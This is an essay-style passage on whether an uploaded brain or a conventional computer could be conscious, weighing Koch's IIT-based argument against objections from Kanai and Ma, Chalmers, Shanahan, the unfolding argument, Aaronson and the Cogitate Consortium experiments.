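IIT also suggests how technology might enlarge a mind without uploading it. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain. Tononi and Koch predict that if these fibres gradually became less effective, a person would continue to have a single experience until the Φ of her whole brain fell below that of each half. A tiny further change would then split her mind in two. They believe this has happened in split-brain patients, whose surgeons cut the fibres.

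They expect the reverse if a future device connected two people's brains. If the link became strong enough for the pair to have a higher Φ than either brain alone, a single "über-mind" would replace both minds.

Kurzweil's merger might have a similar result if the cloud ran on neuromorphic hardware. A small circuit might join a person's main complex and add to what she experiences. But if the cloud were itself conscious, a weak link would leave it outside her consciousness, and a strong enough link would replace both minds with one.

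## Objections to Koch's argument and the replies

When Koch compares a simulated brain to a simulated rainstorm, he assumes that a running simulation only describes what it simulates. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reply that a computer can both simulate a brain and realise its causal structure. In their terms, a machine simulates a brain when somebody interprets its states as standing for the brain's states. It realises the brain's causal structure when its own physical states depend on one another as the brain's do, whether or not anybody interprets them. Calling a machine a simulation therefore does not show that it lacks whatever consciousness requires.

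Their example is a system with two parts, X and Y, and an input, each either on or off. At each clock tick, X takes Y's previous state, and Y takes X's previous state, reversed if the input is on. The output is X's state. Three machines could produce the same outputs. The first has one register for X and one for Y, and updates them by this rule. The second is a long chain of circuits with a new pair of components for every tick. The third is a table that lists the output for every possible history of inputs.

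The machines differ if somebody forces Y to stay on. In the first machine, holding one register on changes everything that follows, as it would in the original system. In the chain, somebody would have to hold a different component at every tick, and nothing in the table corresponds to Y. Kanai and Ma therefore count only the first machine as realising the system.

An emulation of Dave seems closer to the first machine than to the table. The emulation stores a number for each neuron's voltage, and changing that number would change the later activity of the other simulated neurons, much as stimulating the real neuron would. Kanai and Ma leave open whether a conventional computer meets all their conditions, and they do not claim to have shown that consciousness depends on this kind of structure. They argue that if it does, any machine that realises the structure is conscious, and anyone who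 disagrees must say what is missing.

Koch can do so because, according to IIT, the computer lacks a large set of parts that physically affect one another as an undivided whole. The analysis of the 117-gate computer shows this for one machine. The objection therefore defeats the rainstorm analogy taken alone, but not the analysis of the hardware. It also counts against an argument in *What we are is more than what we do*, where Tononi and his colleague Larissa Albantakis write that a simulation has no causal structure because it is virtual and so, by definition, cannot exist by itself. But a running program is also a changing pattern of electric charge in a chip, and no one can establish by definition what that pattern lacks.

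### Which level counts

IIT provides a further reason not to treat the hardware behind each simulated neuron as a single part. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) accept a group of components as a single part only if the group is integrated, and more integrated than any combination of its constituents. They argue that otherwise one could build something out of nothing.

The components that represent a simulated neuron would probably fail this test, because they share a processor with every other simulated neuron and IIT does not let parts overlap. Even a grouping that passed might have no experience, because the theory counts only the scale with the highest Φ.

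Kanai and Ma question both steps. They think that starting with transistors is a choice made from outside the system, and that the computer's real units might be mixtures of many hardware variables. They also do not assume that experience occurs at only one scale, so a computer might have an experience at the scale of the program, whatever its transistors were doing. But IIT has a method for choosing the right scale, and they do not. They say that whether a simulation could be conscious depends on IIT's rule, but not that the rule is wrong.

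This is a weak point in Koch's case. Tononi and Boly base the rule on IIT's starting point that every experience has definite limits. A person's visual field does have a border, but that gives little support to the claim that a physical system cannot have experiences at two scales at once.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

In his best-known argument for functionalism, Chalmers imagines that a man called Dave is gradually uploaded while his behaviour stays the same. If Dave's consciousness suddenly vanished, a single neuron would have made the difference between full experience and none. If it faded, at some stage he would see a dull pink while sincerely insisting that he saw bright red, although there was nothing wrong with his reasoning. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that Dave's experience would stay the same.

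Defenders of IIT can accept either outcome. A sudden change is less strange on their theory, since Tononi and Koch already expect one when the fibres between the two halves of a brain weaken. As for fading, Tononi and Boly hold that thoughts exist only as contents of experience. On that view, the half-replaced Dave would go on saying "bright red" with less and less thought behind the words, rather than thinking clearly but getting his own experience wrong. This is consistent, but it means that fluent, sensible speech does not guarantee that the speaker is thinking.

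### Twin Tononi

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, aims a version of the argument at Tononi and Koch. Shanahan imagines tiny robots entering Tononi's brain without his knowledge. They relay each neuron's inputs to an external computer, which simulates the neuron and sends back its output. Once two connected neurons are both simulated, so is their connection, and the physical feedback that IIT requires gradually disappears. The result, Twin Tononi, behaves just as Tononi would have and keeps defending IIT. Then somebody shows him a scan proving that his neurons are idle and that a computer is producing everything he says.

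Twin Tononi has three options:

1. He can refuse to believe the scan.
2. He can accept that he is not conscious.
3. He can give up his view that a digital simulation cannot be conscious.

Shanahan sets aside the first as unreasonable, since the scan is correct. He thinks the second is very unlikely, because Tononi and Koch regard their own consciousness as the one thing they can be certain of, and whatever makes Tononi say this will make his twin say it too. That leaves the third, so to keep their theory, Tononi and Koch would have to insist that the twin was a zombie, a system that behaves like a conscious person but experiences nothing.

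They can do this without contradicting themselves. Both sides would predict the twin's change of mind, because he behaves like Tononi. If the real Tononi saw such a scan of his own head, he would be right to abandon IIT, because he would know that he was conscious. A zombie would say the same words without knowing anything. The story shows that nobody else could tell which of the two was speaking, but it does not refute IIT.

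Shanahan then supposes that the robots can switch Tononi's own neurons back on, after updating them with everything the twin has learned. Somebody tortures the twin and then restores Tononi, who remembers the agony and complains. When he learns what happened, he can still say that the memories are horrible to have, even though they are false. So Shanahan offers him $10,000 to go through it again, and promises to erase the memory of the torture before restoring him. If IIT is right, nobody will suffer at any point. Shanahan expects even the most dedicated believer in IIT to refuse.

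He is probably right, but someone can refuse without rejecting the theory. Even a person who was 95% sure of IIT would, by agreeing, accept a one-in-twenty chance of torture for $10,000. The same caution applies to Koch's view that deleting an upload would not harm it.

Shanahan's argument about self-knowledge is harder to answer. A chain of events among Tononi's neurons makes him say that he is conscious. He has not scanned his brain and calculated its Φ. A matching chain in the computer makes his simulated twin say the same thing, though the computer has hardly any Φ. Shanahan concludes that Φ plays no part in what either of them says, and that it is hard to see why Tononi's claim is better justified than his twin's. He contrasts them with an imaginary machine that, unlike people, can calculate the Φ of any system, including itself. If engineers rebuilt that machine from digital parts,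 it would correctly report that it was not conscious.

One reply relies on IIT's principle that only what exists for itself can cause anything. On this principle, Tononi's experience makes him speak, even if his neurons make his words predictable, while his twin has no experience that could make him speak. If so, Tononi's claim is true and has the right kind of cause. But the reply is convincing only to someone who already accepts much of IIT, and it still doesn't help a listener tell the two apart.

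### Feed-forward copies

In *The Unfolding Argument* (2019), Doerig, Schurger and colleagues turn this difficulty into an objection to IIT as a scientific theory. Signals in a recurrent network can return to the parts they came from, but in a feed-forward network they only move onwards, so no part can affect its own future and Φ is zero. Yet for any recurrent network, there is a feed-forward one that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

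Kanai and Ma describe how to build a feedback-free copy of a brain as a chain of circuits, with a new set of components for each tick of the clock. The copy would be enormous and work only for a limited time. For 86 billion neurons that update every millisecond, one second of activity would take 86 trillion components. But the argument depends only on such a copy being possible in principle, which IIT's defenders grant. *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that machines without feedback could in principle perform any computation, including those behind complex human behaviour.

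The argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which it interprets through what people report.
2. Every recurrent system has a feed-forward counterpart with the same inputs and outputs, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems without looking inside them.
4. Researchers cannot assume from the start that a certain kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they are trying to discover.

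If supporters of IIT accept that a feed-forward copy could be conscious, their theory is false. If they deny it, no experiment could support the theory, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that it is therefore outside science.

They imagine a surgeon who replaces the recurrent circuits that process sound in a patient's brain with a feed-forward implant. The implant sends the same signals to the rest of her brain, so she still says she enjoys the sound of the rain even though, according to IIT, she no longer hears it. In the opposite case, an engineer could insert a component with a high Φ into a feed-forward network, then add another that cancels its effect on the output. The machine might report seeing a cat when, according to IIT, it was smelling ham.

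A conventional computer running an upload is not strictly feed-forward, but it raises the same problem. Koch says the upload differs from Dave in a way that no conversation with it could reveal.

Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, answers that the argument leaves out first-person experience. A healthy adult who reports seeing red can check that report against her experience, but if IIT is right, a feed-forward copy has no experience to check against, so its reports cannot count against the theory. Albantakis wants researchers to test theories on people whose experience is hardly in doubt, then apply the most successful theory to other systems. Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, similarly argue that science must explain experience itself as well as the behaviour and brain activity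 that accompany it.

Critics reply that researchers can learn about a person's experience only from her reports and other measurements, which brings back the original problem. They are right about the measurements, but the fourth premise is too strict. Once researchers have found a reliable link between reports and brain activity in healthy people, they can reasonably use it to judge whether a patient who cannot speak is conscious. Functionalists also go beyond the evidence if they say that a feed-forward brain would be conscious. So researchers can still test IIT on people, but the unfolding argument weakens the step from people to machines that Koch needs.

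It also suggests another explanation for the evidence in IIT's favour. Feed-forward networks usually need many more neurons than recurrent ones, and the size of the skull limits how many a brain can have. Albantakis describes simulations in which simple agents with limited resources evolved higher integrated information over many generations when their environments were complex enough. She thinks this explains why consciousness and intelligence go together in animals. Doerig and colleagues would say that a high Φ indicates efficient processing, which happens to accompany consciousness in people.

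### Conscious grids

In *Giulio Tononi and Me* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson continued an argument with Tononi about very simple circuits. A two-input XOR gate switches on when exactly one input is on. Aaronson had pointed out that a large enough network of these gates, connected so that no part was only weakly linked to the rest, would have a higher Φ than a human brain, even if it did nothing that anyone would call intelligent. Tononi agreed that the network would be conscious and added that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be.

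The Φ of a square grid grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates. Splitting a grid of a million gates in half means cutting about a thousand connections, while splitting a line of gates of any length means cutting only one. IIT therefore implies that a large grid is conscious but a line is not.

Aaronson thinks this disqualifies the theory. He argues that a definition of consciousness has to agree with the clearest cases before anyone can trust it on difficult ones. A thermometer that showed boiling water as colder than ice would be useless. Tononi replied that a theory should be tested against facts, not intuitions. For example, the cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons and the cortex only 16 billion, but people who lose the cerebellum remain conscious. IIT attributes this to the lack of sideways connections between the cerebellum's modules.

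Aaronson replied that nobody knows whether the cerebellum has its own experience, and that neuroscientists just find the idea implausible. If Tononi can rely on their judgement about the cerebellum, he cannot dismiss the same kind of judgement about a grid. Tononi also argued that looking at a blank wall is a rich experience of countless places and the relations between them, and that a grid has a matching structure. Aaronson asked why looking at a rope would not show that a line of gates is conscious too. He also found no derivation of Φ from the theory's postulates and noted that the definition of Φ kept changing.

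Albantakis points out that any complete theory implies that some very simple system is conscious. In global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when a widespread network makes it available to the rest of the brain. Two neurons connected to a small recurrent network might meet that condition, and it would be arbitrary to add a minimum size to exclude them. This is a good defence of IIT's claim that a tiny circuit has a trace of experience, but it does not address the case of a grid that has more Φ than a person.

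The grids also make Koch's conclusion about computers less general. A chip with a large enough lattice of gates, each affecting its neighbours, might be highly conscious whatever program it ran. But there is no reason to expect its experience to resemble Dave's.

### Experiments and the charge of pseudoscience

In 2025 a group of laboratories called the Cogitate Consortium published a test of IIT against global workspace theory in *Nature*. Supporters of both theories helped design the test and agreed on the predictions in advance. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity with MRI scanners, magnetic sensors or electrodes inside the skull.

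IIT predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay active and synchronized for as long as a person saw the image. Global workspace theory predicted that the front of the brain would also carry information about the image, with a burst of activity when it appeared and another when it vanished. Some areas at the back did stay active for the predicted length of time, but the researchers did not find lasting synchrony between them. The front carried some information about what people saw but not all of it, and the second burst was mostly missing.

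The experiment did not measure Φ. Albantakis mentions a distinction between "weak" IIT, the search for brain activity that goes with integrated information, and "strong" IIT, a claim about what consciousness is in any system. Koch's conclusions about computers depend on the strong version, which the experiment could test only indirectly. Researchers are now testing a more distinctive prediction, that neurons can contribute to an experience even while silent, because of what they could do. Confirmation would support the idea that causal structure matters as well as activity.

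Critics object that the experiments do not test all of the theory's claims. In 2023, after the consortium announced its first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience, partly because its core claims remained untested. In 2025 *Nature Neuroscience* published a paper from each side. Calling IIT pseudoscience seems wrong, because its supporters committed themselves to a prediction that then failed. But the critics are right that nobody has tested what IIT implies about computers. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Consciousness and the Overton window of science, Part IV*, does not expect evidence from neuroscience to settle the dispute, because the rival groups disagree about metaphysics.

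### Doubts that do not depend on IIT

If IIT is false, Koch has no good reason to insist that a conscious system must be a single physical whole. Computers and brains would still differ in causal structure, but nobody would know whether the difference mattered. His conclusion that an upload would feel next to nothing might still be true, but it would be unsupported. His argument from complexity would be unaffected because it does not use IIT.

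The theory could also be partly right. If consciousness required physical feedback among many parts, Koch could give up the exact formula for Φ and keep most of his case against conventional computers. Giving up the rule that experience occurs at only one scale would weaken that case more, because the running program might then have an experience.

Some rival theories leave open whether an upload would be conscious. According to recurrent processing theory, a person consciously sees something when later stages of the visual system send signals back to earlier ones. Albantakis notes that this can be read as requiring either physical connections or a certain kind of algorithm. An upload on a conventional computer could run the algorithm but might lack the physical connections.

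The neuroscientist Anil Seth has a different reason for doubt, because he defends biological naturalism, which ties consciousness to life. According to a blog post, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, he allows that an AI might be conscious if it were "in some relevant sense alive". This requirement is stricter than Koch's, since a neuromorphic copy of Dave's brain could have all the right connections without being alive. Kanai and Ma ask the same of Seth as they do of Koch. If metabolism or cell chemistry is essential, he has to say what it does for consciousness that no other material could do.
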